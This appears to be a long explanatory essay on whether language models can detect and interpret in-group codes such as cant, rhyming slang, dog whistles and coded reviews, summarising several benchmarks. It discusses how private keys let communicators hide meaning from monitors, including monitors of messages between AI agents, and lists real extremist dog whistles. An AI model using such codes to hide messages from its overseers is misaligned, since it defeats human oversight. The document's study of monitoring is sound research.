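# Can language models monitor in-group codes whose key is never stated?

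## What is an in-group code, and where is its key?

An in-group code is wording whose intended meaning depends on knowledge that members of a group share and outsiders lack. One example is the question "Are you a friend of Dorothy?", which most English speakers would take to be about an acquaintance. Gay people in the United States long used it as a discreet way to find out whether a stranger was gay too. Michael Waters, in an article on the history of such signals, describes the question as a stock opener and notes that queer people could talk this way in front of hostile eavesdroppers such as the police.

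The *key* to a code is whatever links its wording to its intended meaning, such as a glossary, a rule, a shared history or a private agreement. A *monitor* is a person or model that reads others' messages in order to flag or explain some of them. Police officers and forum moderators have long done this work. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, now do much of the reading, including some messages between AI agents. People can hide meaning from a monitor without encryption if they have a key that the monitor lacks.

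In the 1980s, US Navy investigators heard an in-group code correctly and knew it mattered, but they lacked its key. According to Now I Know's *Why Dorothy Couldn’t Surrender*, they were watching gay bars near a base in the Chicago area and learned that many of the people they spoke with called themselves friends of Dorothy. They concluded that Dorothy was a real woman and set out to find her. Mental Floss' *How ‘Friend of Dorothy’ Became Code in the Gay Community*, which takes the story from Randy Shilts's 1993 book on gay people in the US military, calls the search futile because she did not exist.

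They lacked the speakers' *common ground*, the knowledge that speakers share and know they share. Herbert Clark's chapter *Common Ground* traces the technical notion to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who built on David Lewis's work on common knowledge. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy each believe that they are meeting at noon. For this to be common ground, each must also take it that the other believes it and that the belief is mutual. An *overhearer*, someone who hears every word of a conversation but takes no part in it, can memorise a glossary and still have to guess whether these two speakers are relying on it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) mention psychological studies of partners who try to hide from an overhearer what they are referring to.

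### The main kinds

*Cant* is special vocabulary that a group uses at least partly to keep outsiders from understanding. Elizabethan thieves and beggars called the night "darkmans" and a justice of the peace a "queer cuffin". *Argot* is another name for cant; in the argot of the Calcutta underworld, a phrase that literally means "cold, cough" stood for notes and coins. *Rhyming slang* replaces a word with a phrase that rhymes with it and often drops the part that rhymes. The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* gives the example "have a butcher's" (from "butcher's hook"), which means "have a look".

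A *euphemism* replaces blunt wording with mild wording, as when a manager "lets someone go". Everybody understands that phrase, so it hides nothing. A euphemism becomes an in-group code when a group picks a substitute that outsiders would read literally. For example, in *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), the philosopher Jennifer Saul describes anti-vaccination groups that avoid content moderation by using carrot, cake and pizza emojis to mean vaccinations.

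A *dog whistle* is an expression with an innocent meaning for the public and a second, often hostile, meaning for an in-group. White supremacists write "88" for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. In Austria, Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday.

These kinds differ in what they hide. *Blow the Dog Whistle* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for cant: it must be ordinary text and not, say, Morse code; its users must share some information that outsiders don't have; and it must be deceptive enough to escape notice. The last condition fits dog whistles well but thieves' cant rather badly, because anyone who overheard "queer cuffin" could tell that something odd was going on, even without knowing what it meant. The coded meaning of "88" on a sweatshirt is easy to look up, but it is hard to tell whether the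 wearer intends that meaning or, for example, graduated in 1988.

### Secrecy and belonging

In *Anti-Languages* (1976), the linguist M. A. K. Halliday doubted that concealment was the main reason people use in-group codes. He defined an anti-society as a society that people set up inside another as a conscious alternative to it, and an *anti-language* as the language that such a society generates. His three cases were the speech of Elizabethan vagabonds, the underworld language of Calcutta, and *grypserka*, the language of inmates in Polish prisons.

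An anti-language in its simplest form keeps the grammar of the surrounding language and replaces some of the vocabulary, mostly in areas that matter to the group: crimes, victims, tools, police and punishments. But it has far more new words than secrecy seems to require. The Calcutta anti-language had 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police". Some of these could have been replacements for words the police had learned, but Halliday put more weight on verbal competition and display, and on the different attitudes that near-synonyms express. Some words also had no equivalent in standard Bengali, such as the thieves' verb for swallowing a stolen object to avoid detection. A monitor using a word-for-word table would need a short explanation for that entry.

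Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who documented the Calcutta language, asked 400 criminals and other "anti-social elements" why they used it. Of the 385 who replied, 158 (41%) named secrecy and 132 (34%) named communicative force or verbal art. People's accounts of their own slang are weak evidence about where it came from, and Halliday warned that most knowledge of anti-languages was on the level of travellers' tales. The Polish evidence is stronger. Inmates divided themselves into "people" and "suckers", and a man could fall to the rank of sucker by selling the language to the police or by maliciously refusing to learn it. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the penalty for refusing, because a man who didn't learn the language would be no threat to its secrecy. Halliday concluded that secrecy is a necessary feature of anti-languages but probably not their major cause, and that their deeper function is to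 maintain an alternative social order and the identities that go with it.

Coded speech both conceals content and displays membership, and these two functions can conflict. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe analysed the comments under one TikTok video about a gesture that Elon Musk made at Donald Trump's inauguration. They found far-right codes in emojis, symbols and numbers, as well as users explaining to others how to use the codes correctly. A group that wants to grow has to teach its key to newcomers, and when it does so in a public comment section, monitors can read the explanations too.

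### Why the speaker can deny it

Dog whistles, unlike cant, let their users deny the coded meaning when someone objects. In an earlier chapter, *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), Saul distinguishes two kinds. With an overt dog whistle, the speaker intends a private message for part of the audience, who recognise it. When George W. Bush spoke in 2003 of the "wonder-working power" in the American people, most listeners heard ordinary political language, while fundamentalist Christians heard a favourite phrase for the power of Christ.

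A covert dog whistle works on people who do not notice it. Saul's main case is an advertisement from the 1988 US presidential campaign about William Horton, a black convict who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. It showed Horton's photograph and never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that greater exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour George H. W. Bush, and that this link began to weaken as soon as Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Strictly speaking, a covert dog whistle is not an in-group code, because its audience has no key. A monitor would have to look for an effect on listeners, and no insider could confirm its interpretation.

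Both sorts are deniable, and philosophers and linguists disagree about why. One proposal is that the second meaning is part of the conventional meaning of the words, much as a contrast is part of the meaning of "but". Someone who calls a neighbour "poor but honest" cannot then deny having suggested a contrast. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready object that speakers cannot deny conventional content, yet people who use dog whistles deny the second meaning all the time. On their account, the listener works out what sort of person is talking, a *persona*, and infers the second meaning from that.

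Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, goes further and argues that code words like "inner city" are not code for anything. In a later article in The Philosophers' Magazine, Khoo explains that the speaker says P, and the audience, which already believes that if P, then Q, infers Q. When the congressman Paul Ryan blamed poverty on a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", listeners who believed that inner cities are mostly black could conclude that he was calling black Americans lazy. His colleague Barbara Lee said this was what he meant. Ryan answered that the comment had nothing to do with race, and he could say so without contradicting himself, because he had asserted only P and his listeners had supplied the link.

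Khoo draws on a 2007 experiment in which participants read a made-up news story about food stamps. Different versions said the programme helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition among white participants only when the story said "inner city". The result shows that this phrase has an effect that "African American" lacks, but not whether it encodes a hidden meaning or only prompts an inference.

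Khoo's account seems to fit "inner city" well but "88" poorly, since "88" plainly has a conventional coded meaning and its deniability comes from the number's many innocent uses. A monitor can look up the candidate meaning of "88" in a glossary, but must still decide whether a particular use is coded. "Inner city" has no agreed second meaning to look up, and two careful readers who know all the facts may still disagree about it.

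Coded terms also lose their deniability over time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle for such terms, in which users weigh the benefit they expect against how deniable the controversial meaning still is. The egg dumplings are far along in this cycle, since an Austrian policeman received a prison sentence for posting them.

### Ciphers and codes

Cryptographers distinguish codes from ciphers, though everyday English uses the words interchangeably. A cipher transforms text by a rule, without regard to what the text means. William Friedman's *Codes and Ciphers* (1961) describes it as working on units of equal length, usually single letters, using a general system and a specific key that can change from message to message. The emperor Augustus, for example, replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet. A code works on units of meaning. The communicators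 hold identical copies of a list that pairs words, phrases or whole sentences with code groups, which may themselves be real words. In the German diplomatic code behind the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, which proposed an alliance to Mexico, the number 13605 stood for "February". *Codes and Nomenclators* (Christensen, 2005) counts about 25,000 plaintext elements and 75,000 code numbers in that codebook.

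The difference between a cipher and a code determines how an outsider can attack the message. Letters occur at steady rates in any written language, so a cipher that always swaps the same letter for the same symbol is easy to break. Friedman reckoned that practically any sensible English message of 25 characters or more in such a cipher can readily be solved. Christensen writes that breaking a cipher is usually a mathematical problem, while breaking a code is usually a linguistic one. If a codebook's numbers run in alphabetical order, an outsider who knows that 091 is "the" and 123 is "you" can tell that 107 is a word between them. But when the pairings are arbitrary, the outsider can work only from how the code groups are used.

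Most in-group codes are codes in this sense, with ordinary words as the code groups. Because the words are ordinary, these codes are also what Friedman calls concealment systems, which hide a message in innocent-looking writing to avoid suspicion. A few are hybrids. For example, "88" came from a letter-to-number rule, but its users now treat it as a fixed expression.

### Where an outsider could find the key

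None of the works above sorts codes by where evidence of the key can be found, so the classification below is provisional. It groups codes by what a monitor would have to read, beyond the message itself, to learn what the message means.

Some keys have been published. The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles* lists 340 English dog whistles with more than 1,000 surface forms, and gives each one's covert meaning and the persona it signals. Writers documented thieves' cant in the sixteenth century. Such material can end up in language models' training data, so a model may have learned the key before it is given a coded message. Success with a published code is therefore some evidence of what the model can recall from its training data, but much less evidence of how it would do with a code that nobody has documented.

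Other keys can be inferred from how people use a term. George W. Bush made a point of opposing the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. That baffled many listeners, since hardly anyone defends the ruling. But anti-abortion commentators bring it up constantly, often as an example of a bad Supreme Court decision that needed overturning, like the one that then protected abortion. Saul explains that the reference works as a dog whistle because it is so common in that setting and so puzzling outside it. A reader could work out the connection from a large sample of anti-abortion commentary, without a glossary.

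The key can also lie in the speakers' shared history, or in what they do afterwards. If one person writes to another, "Same as at Anna's wedding," no amount of other people's text will reveal the meaning. A monitor would need information about what happened at the wedding or what the two do next. If a delivery follows every time someone asks after a cousin's health, that pattern is evidence, but it lies outside the conversation and may come too late to be useful.

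The last case is a private agreement that left no trace. Two people agree, face to face, that "lovely weather" will mean "go ahead". They could have agreed that it would mean "call it off", and the message would have been identical. A monitor that sees only the message cannot tell which meaning they chose, however intelligent it is. It might still notice that the remark is out of place, for example because it was raining. Friedman similarly observed that most practical ciphers can be broken when the correspondence is voluminous and regular, while an isolated short message may resist solution indefinitely.

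Codes move between these classes, mostly towards the more exposed ones. Each time people reuse a private phrase, they add to the record of how they use it. The Navy failed to decode "friend of Dorothy" in the 1980s, but magazine articles now explain it.

### Three tasks and their scores

A monitor may face three different tasks. *Detection* is deciding whether a message or word carries a coded meaning. *Interpretation* is saying what that meaning is. *Discovery* is finding coded terms that are on no existing list. The naval investigators succeeded at detection but failed at interpretation. A model may just as easily do the reverse, correctly explaining what "88" means to neo-Nazis but misjudging whether a given 88 is a greeting or a year. A good score on one task is therefore poor evidence about the others.

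Researchers usually score detection and discovery by counting. If 20 of 1,000 messages are coded, the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are coded, is 2%. Suppose Monitor A flags 25 messages, and 15 of those are coded. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are coded, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its *recall*, the share of coded messages that it flags, is 15/20, or 0.75. Accuracy would be a bad measure here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 980 of the 1,000 messages.

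An *F-score* combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The value of β sets the balance between precision and recall. F1 (β = 1) weighs them equally, while F0.5 (β = 0.5) favours precision. Suppose monitor B flags only 16 of the same messages, 12 of them coded.

| | Flagged | Really coded | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
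| Monitor A | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Monitor B | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The two monitors have equal F1 scores. B has the higher F0.5 score because it raises four false alarms to A's ten, though it misses three more coded messages. Which is better depends on how harmful a false accusation is compared with a missed message, which a formula can't determine.

All of these numbers also depend on knowing which 20 messages are coded, which is often a judgement call when speech is deniable. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted support for an artist whose mural contained what Saul calls classic anti-Jewish dog whistles, among them hook-nosed bankers. Saul at first thought that Corbyn could not have missed them. But many of Saul's friends in Britain didn't see them, and were sceptical when Saul pointed them out, which left Saul unsure what Corbyn had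 recognised. The people who label a test set make the same kind of judgement, usually about strangers, and their mistakes distort the measured precision and recall.

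## Can a model decode rhyming slang when the rhyme is left out?

Rhyming slang follows a simple rule, but knowing the rule often isn't enough to decode a term. Speakers replace "look" with "butcher's hook", then drop "hook", the only part that rhymes. The remaining word, "butcher's", has no connection to "look" in sound or meaning.

Leaving off the rhyming part is technically called *hemiteleia*. Whether speakers do it depends on convention, as Zoltán explains in *Peculiarities of Cockney Rhyming Slang*. For instance, they shorten "apples and pears" (stairs) to "apples", but they always call The Sun newspaper the "currant bun".

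Speakers can also make rhyming slang from a word that is already rhyming slang. They rhymed "arse" with "bottle and glass" and cut that to "bottle". They then rhymed "bottle" with "Aristotle", which they cut to "Aris" (or "arris"), and rhymed "Aris" with "plaster of Paris", which they cut to "plaster". An outsider who hears "plaster" would have to undo three cuts and three rhymes to get back to "arse".

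Some of the rhymes work only in a London accent, which ordinary spelling doesn't record. "Joanna" means a piano, but London Museum points out that it rhymes only if you say "piana". "Charing Cross" means a horse, and rhymes if you pronounce "horse" as "hoss". The first link in the chain above also depends on accent, since "glass" rhymes with "arse" in London but not in Leeds.

Working out the rhyme may not be enough to find the meaning. "Kettle" means a watch, and Zoltán traces it to "kettle and hob", which rhymes with "fob", the small pocket where men used to keep their watches. A clipped form can also have several meanings. "Brass" may be short for "brass tacks" (facts), "brass band" (hand) or "brass nail" (tail, which is itself slang for a prostitute). Even a whole phrase can be ambiguous. "Vera Lynn", the name of a wartime singer, has stood for gin, chin and skin (a cigarette paper).

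### Recalling a term and working one out

A model could get "butcher's" right without decoding anything. John Camden Hotten's slang dictionary included a glossary of rhyming slang in 1859, and people have been publishing lists ever since, so the key to the well-known terms is public. A model that has learned those lists would do better than most people. In a 2012 London Museum survey, only 20% of people knew that "rabbit and pork" means "talk". But the same model might fail on a term that someone made up last week.

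To see what decoding a new term involves, suppose that some friends invent one, and one of them texts another: "Hurry up or we'll miss the traffic." The sentence is a little odd, because people are usually glad to miss the traffic. An outsider who suspected rhyming slang could take three steps:

1. Complete the phrase. "Traffic" could be the start of "traffic light", "traffic jam" or "traffic cone", among others.
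2. List rhymes for the missing word. "Light" gives bite, fight, flight, height, kite and night. "Jam" gives ham, pram, scam and tram. "Cone" gives bone, loan, phone and throne.
3. Keep the words that fit the sentence. People hurry so as not to miss a flight, a tram or a fight (say, a boxing match).

Three of the fourteen rhymes remain, and any of them could fit the sentence. Real lists of rhymes are also far longer. *PhonologyBench* (2024), an early test of what models know about pronunciation, took its answers from an online rhyming dictionary that listed an average of about 1,200 rhymes per word, including near-rhymes.

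A more capable model would find the three remaining candidates more reliably, but it still couldn't rule any of them out from the sentence alone. It could guess "flight", since people worry more about missing flights than boxing matches, and it would often be right. To do better, it would need information from outside the sentence, such as an earlier message about passports.

### Do models know what rhymes?

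Searches of the research literature and the web in late 2026 found no published benchmark of rhyming slang with the rhyme left out. Researchers have published tests of the separate skills that decoding requires. These tests can show whether a model lacks one of those skills, but not how often it would complete all the steps in a row or whether it would try them unprompted on an innocent-looking text message.

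Listing rhymes looks like the weak point, because most language models learn from text rather than speech. Early results were poor. In *Should Large Language Models Go to School for Phonology?*, Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models. When they asked GPT-4 (2023) for five rhymes for a given word, 78% of its answers were right for common words and 40% for rare ones. For "coyote" it offered "riot", "pilot" and "violet", which are spelled vaguely like "coyote" but don't rhyme with it.

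Later models made the same kind of mistake. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 or early 2025, to find the end rhymes in a hundred poems in each of seven languages. On the English poems, the models' F1 scores against human experts ranged from 0.57 to 0.67, while two experts scored 0.88 against each other. The models often missed rhymes with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days". They also grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" together, apparently because all four end in "e". Relying on spelling would make rhyming slang harder to decode, because a model has to match "pears" with "stairs" and "pork" with "talk".

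Models struggle with rhyme partly because of how they read text. They read it in chunks, called *tokens*, and a common word is often a single token, so the model never sees its letters separately. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) tested six fairly small models for knowledge of rhyme. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell rhyming pairs from other pairs, using only rhymes whose endings are spelled differently, such as "night" and "kite". With Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the classifier was right 80% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. When they put slashes between the letters to make the model read them one at a time, accuracy rose to 85%. This suggests that the model had learned a fair amount about sound from text alone, and that tokenization hid some of it.

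A bigger gain comes from letting a model reason in writing before it answers. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) took well-known four-character Chinese idioms and swapped in other characters with the same pronunciation. The results look like nonsense, and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Native speakers recovered the original idiom nearly every time, while GPT-4o (2024) did so 62% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, 98%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without reasoning, scored 15% without it and 56% with it. The models' written reasoning suggests that they spell the words out in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Roman letters, and then work from the spelling. People hear the match instead, but this makes little difference for monitoring.

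Yue and colleagues also gave the models sentences containing a pun. All of them spotted the pun word about 90% of the time or more, but they were worse at naming the word it stood for. GPT-4o named it 71% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 81%. This is the same gap between detection and interpretation, but here it comes from sound. *PunGraph* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, whose wrong guesses at the word behind a pun often sounded quite unlike the pun word.

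Loakman's (2026) doctoral thesis, *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Glean*, concludes that models' understanding of sound-based language remains weak, mainly because they train only on written text. This fairly summarises the results so far, but probably underrates the best models of late 2026, which are now excellent at cryptic crosswords. A cryptic clue contains a definition of the answer and, separately, wordplay that builds it. Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, gives the example "Note invested in aluminium raised capital", with a four-letter answer. The note "mi" goes inside "Al", the chemical symbol for aluminium, to make "Amil". "Raised" means that this is read backwards, which gives Lima, the capital of Peru. Other clues rely on words that sound alike, or on swapping the first sounds of two words.

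Chatterjee gave current models the seven puzzles from the *Times* Crossword Championship of October 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released the month before, solved every puzzle on all three attempts, answering 630 clues without a mistake. It typically took about four and a half minutes per puzzle, while the human champion needed ten minutes for the final. Claude Fable 5 completed 19 of its 21 attempts, and the other two failed because a safety filter blocked the puzzle.

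These puzzles were new, so the models can't have memorised the answers. A model that can solve them could very likely also complete "traffic light" and run through the rhymes. But a crossword solver gets a lot of help that a monitor reading text messages doesn't. The solver knows that there is a puzzle, has a definition of the answer, knows how many letters it has, and gets some of those letters from the answers that cross it. Chatterjee found that models' success on single clues rose by 33 to 50 percentage points once they had three or more letters. In the "traffic" example, the letter count alone would be enough to choose between the candidates, because "flight" has six letters, "fight" five and "tram" four.

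### Slang that models haven't met

Older language models knew American slang better than British slang. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) took sentences from film subtitles and compared the probability a model gave a slang word with the probability it gave a plain substitute, as in "that jacket is blazing" and "that jacket is excellent". BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, released between 2018 and 2022, all gave UK slang a lower probability relative to the plain substitute than they gave US slang, though the gap was smaller for GPT-3. The comparison used only 59 American and 161 British pairs.

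Yet when asked whether a sentence contained slang, the models detected British slang more often. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models treat rare usages as slang. If so, less familiar words are easier for a model to flag. An old model might well have flagged "butcher's" as out of place in "have a butcher's" without being able to explain what it meant.

Language models have trouble with new slang because their training data stops at some date. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* reports on a 2025 paper by Manisha Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade. Mehta tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on the youngest generation's slang and found that they didn't recognize "ate that up", "secure the bag" or "sigma".

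Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured this more carefully in *KoAGE*, testing 21 models, some of them from 2026, on new Korean words. They dated each word to separate those that existed before a model's training data ended from those that came later. Gemini 3 Flash could define 65% of the earlier words but only 26% of the later ones, or 52% when given a single sentence showing the word in use. Across the 13 commercial models, such a sentence raised the average for later words from 11% to 31%, so one example helps a lot, but most models still couldn't define most of the later words.

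The same test has the closest thing to evidence about elision. The Korean word *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps only one syllable from each of three words. About half of the colloquial words in the test are abbreviations or blends of this sort, and they were the hardest group. Given only the word, the commercial models defined 27% of them, compared with 37% of official-sounding terms, which are mostly whole words strung together. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are bad at working out the meaning of a form with missing parts. Rhyming slang should be harder still, because "butcher's" keeps no part of "look", the word it stands for.

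Kim and colleagues also asked the models to choose the process that had formed each word, such as blending or abbreviation. For words from before the cutoff, the commercial models chose correctly 54% of the time, and only 57% when given the correct definition. A model can evidently have a word's meaning without being able to work out how people arrived at it, which is what decoding new rhyming slang requires.

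### Complaints in code

The closest current benchmark to rhyming slang in real use is a set of restaurant and hotel reviews. Some Chinese-speaking customers in the United States want to warn one another about bad food without the owner finding out, so they write Google Maps reviews that only other Chinese speakers can decode. One review reads "Newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly. *Bao chi* would literally mean "newspaper eat", and the reviewer writes that in English. As with "butcher's", the written text leaves out the step that depends on sound.

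*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) introduces CodedLang, a dataset of 7,744 Chinese reviews, 900 of which contain coded language. The paper sorts the codes into seven classes. The two largest replace characters with others that sound the same or similar, producing either a real phrase with another meaning (333 reviews) or a meaningless one (292). The third largest uses spellings in letters or phonetic symbols (200). The other four cover emojis, characters that look alike, sounds borrowed across languages, and text that nobody could decode.

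They then asked five models whether each review contained coded language, after giving them a definition and some examples:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

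The scores of the three newer models are decent, and a frontier model of late 2026 might well beat them. But they are a better measure of how models handle familiar codes than new ones. Wan and colleagues found most of the coded reviews by searching for expressions already in a dictionary, which they kept extending, and they acknowledge that this misses rare and inventive codes. The reviews also date from 2022 or earlier, so the models had years of similar writing to learn from. And some of the codes hide very little. The most common one, which appears 102 times, replaces the everyday word for "of" with a similar-sounding character to sound cute.

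False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the dataset, where coded reviews are rarer. They make up 12% of CodedLang, but when Wan and colleagues read 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. The class that includes "Newspaper eat" shows how many false alarms a rare class can produce. GPT-5 mini correctly identified all seven reviews in the class, but also put more than a hundred others there.

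A model can flag a review without understanding it, so a second task, predicting the reviewer's rating from one to five stars, is a better test of interpretation. All five models did worse on coded reviews than on uncoded ones. GPT-5 mini's mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual stars) was 0.52 on uncoded reviews and 0.68 on coded ones, and Llama's rose from 0.67 to 1.30. These are different reviews, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the codes. A fairer comparison uses three versions of each coded review, with the coded words replaced by a placeholder, left as written, or replaced by their meanings.

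| Error in predicted stars | Code hidden | As written | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

DeepSeek did much better with the coded words than with a blank in their place. Decoding the words for it brought no further gain, so it could apparently read most of the codes that mattered. GPT-5 mini did no better with the coded words than with a blank, but improved when given the decoded words. The two small models did worse with the coded words than with a blank, presumably because they took the words literally.

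## How well do models recognise and explain extremist dog whistles?

Extremist dog whistles should be easier for a language model than slang a group of friends invented last week, because journalists, researchers and political opponents write so much about them. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. They compiled the Allen Institute's glossary from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and wikis, and used it to test a 2022 version of GPT-3, whose training data probably included many of the published explanations.

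Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the meaning of 480 terms and variants, wording the question in twelve ways. Some versions explained what a dog whistle is, and some asked what the term "secretly" means. Mendelsohn then read all 5,760 answers. The table shows how many gave the coded meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
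| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

The terms were the same in all four cells, so most of the failures in the first cell weren't gaps in what GPT-3 had learned. At least one of the twelve wordings got it to give the right meaning for 80.3% of the dog whistles. But this is weak evidence that GPT-3 could work as a monitor, because the best prompts told it that the term had a secret meaning, which a monitor reading an unfamiliar message doesn't know. Mendelsohn and colleagues had already detected the dog whistles, so GPT-3 only had to interpret them.

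GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal terms used by politicians, such as "family values", but in only 29.4% of answers about informal terms used on internet forums. It was also worse at transphobic dog whistles than at racist or antisemitic ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest this is because transphobic terms are newer and often appear in screen names and profiles rather than in posts. They also note that their test couldn't show whether GPT-3 had learned the meanings from how extremists use the terms or had just memorised articles that expose them.

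When asked to list dog whistles, GPT-3 named 153 of the 340 in the glossary (45%). The gap between registers was even wider here, with GPT-3 naming 69.4% of the formal terms and 12.9% of the informal ones. About two thirds of its frequent suggestions were dog whistles. Many of the others were open stereotypes, which aren't coded, or phrases that tend to accompany prejudice, such as "I'm not racist but".

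Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that Perspective API, a widely used program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, gave hateful sentences lower scores when they used coded wording.

The study ended with a test of GPT-4, then newly released, on a handful of real messages. GPT-4 correctly explained that "cosmopolitan elite" referred to Jews and "inner city" to black people. It also correctly identified "did you see Kyle?" as covertly white supremacist, but it missed that the phrase sounds like "Sieg Heil" and made up a different reason. So few messages can't show how often this happens, but a moderator who relied on that explanation would have had a false reason for a correct verdict.

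### The same word, coded and uncoded

As with "88", a monitor has to tell the coded uses of most listed terms from the ordinary ones. "Soy" usually means soybeans, but on some forums it marks a man as liberal and therefore weak. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, built a test around this problem. They collected 100 short texts. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter contained a listed word in an innocent sense, and a quarter contained no listed word. The models had to decide whether there was a dog whistle, point to it and define it. These are their F1 scores, as percentages, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

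| | Crowdworkers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 64.8 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
| Which words? | 33.6 | 61.4 | 68.2 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| What does it mean? | 29.7 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 73.5 |

All four models, which date from 2022 to 2023, beat the human participants. These were 62 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who could choose their answers from a list of seven options. Beating them is a low bar, since dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by outsiders like these, and Kruk and colleagues didn't test experts.

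Scores fell at every step from the first question to the last. Models often answered correctly that a text contained a dog whistle, which earned full marks on the first question, and then pointed to a different phrase that was provocative but not coded.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by telling each model a word's coded meaning and asking which of about ten sentences used the word in that sense. They repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4 reached 96.2% precision, with reduced recall. So GPT-4 was fairly good at separating coded from ordinary uses once it had been told the coded meaning.

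The method was less precise on a large scale. GPT-4 labelled 16,550 passages as coded, out of more than 100,000 from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a word from the glossary. In a hand check of 400 of these labels, 85.3% were right. Some of the errors came from the glossary's definitions. It lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle about Muslims, but some Reddit users were applying the word to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

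Most of the remaining errors involved people discussing a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001 the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims abroad feared an American war on Islam. Her speech contains a word listed in the glossary and evokes the association given there, but she was criticising that association. Kruk and colleagues point out that scholars disagree about whether a dog whistle requires intent. If it doesn't, some of these cases might not be errors.

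### Nineteen million forum posts

Both of these tests started from a published glossary, which favours terms that outsiders have already noticed. *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"; de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) instead took its terms from forum posts. It used all 19.4 million public posts up to November 2024 from Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. A statistical method picked out 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and human experts judged which were in-group language.

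The experts were doctoral researchers in sociology who study these groups. For each word, they considered whether seeing it used in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 of the Incels words and 399 of the Stormfront words. Only one expert judged each forum's full list, although in a trial on 50 words per forum the experts had agreed well with one of the paper's authors.

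This question covers more than in-group codes. The experts also accepted the names of people who matter to the group, and words that have since spread to the general public, such as "incel". They were also told to include borderline cases. Using a word like "incel" reveals something about a person but no longer hides anything. The test therefore measures recognition of what Halliday would have called an anti-language, including the parts used to show belonging rather than to keep secrets.

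de Kock and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and one version of Mixtral. There were three tasks:

- *Classification*: given a word, decide whether it is in-group language.
- *Retrieval*: given a post, list all the in-group language in it.
- *Decoding*: given a word that the experts had accepted, define it.

They also varied how much information the model got. The simplest prompt gave only the word and a general definition of in-group language. A fuller one added the experts' instructions, which included the name and ideology of the forum. For classification and decoding, there were two further versions, one that added a single post containing the word and one that added ten.

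#### Detecting the words

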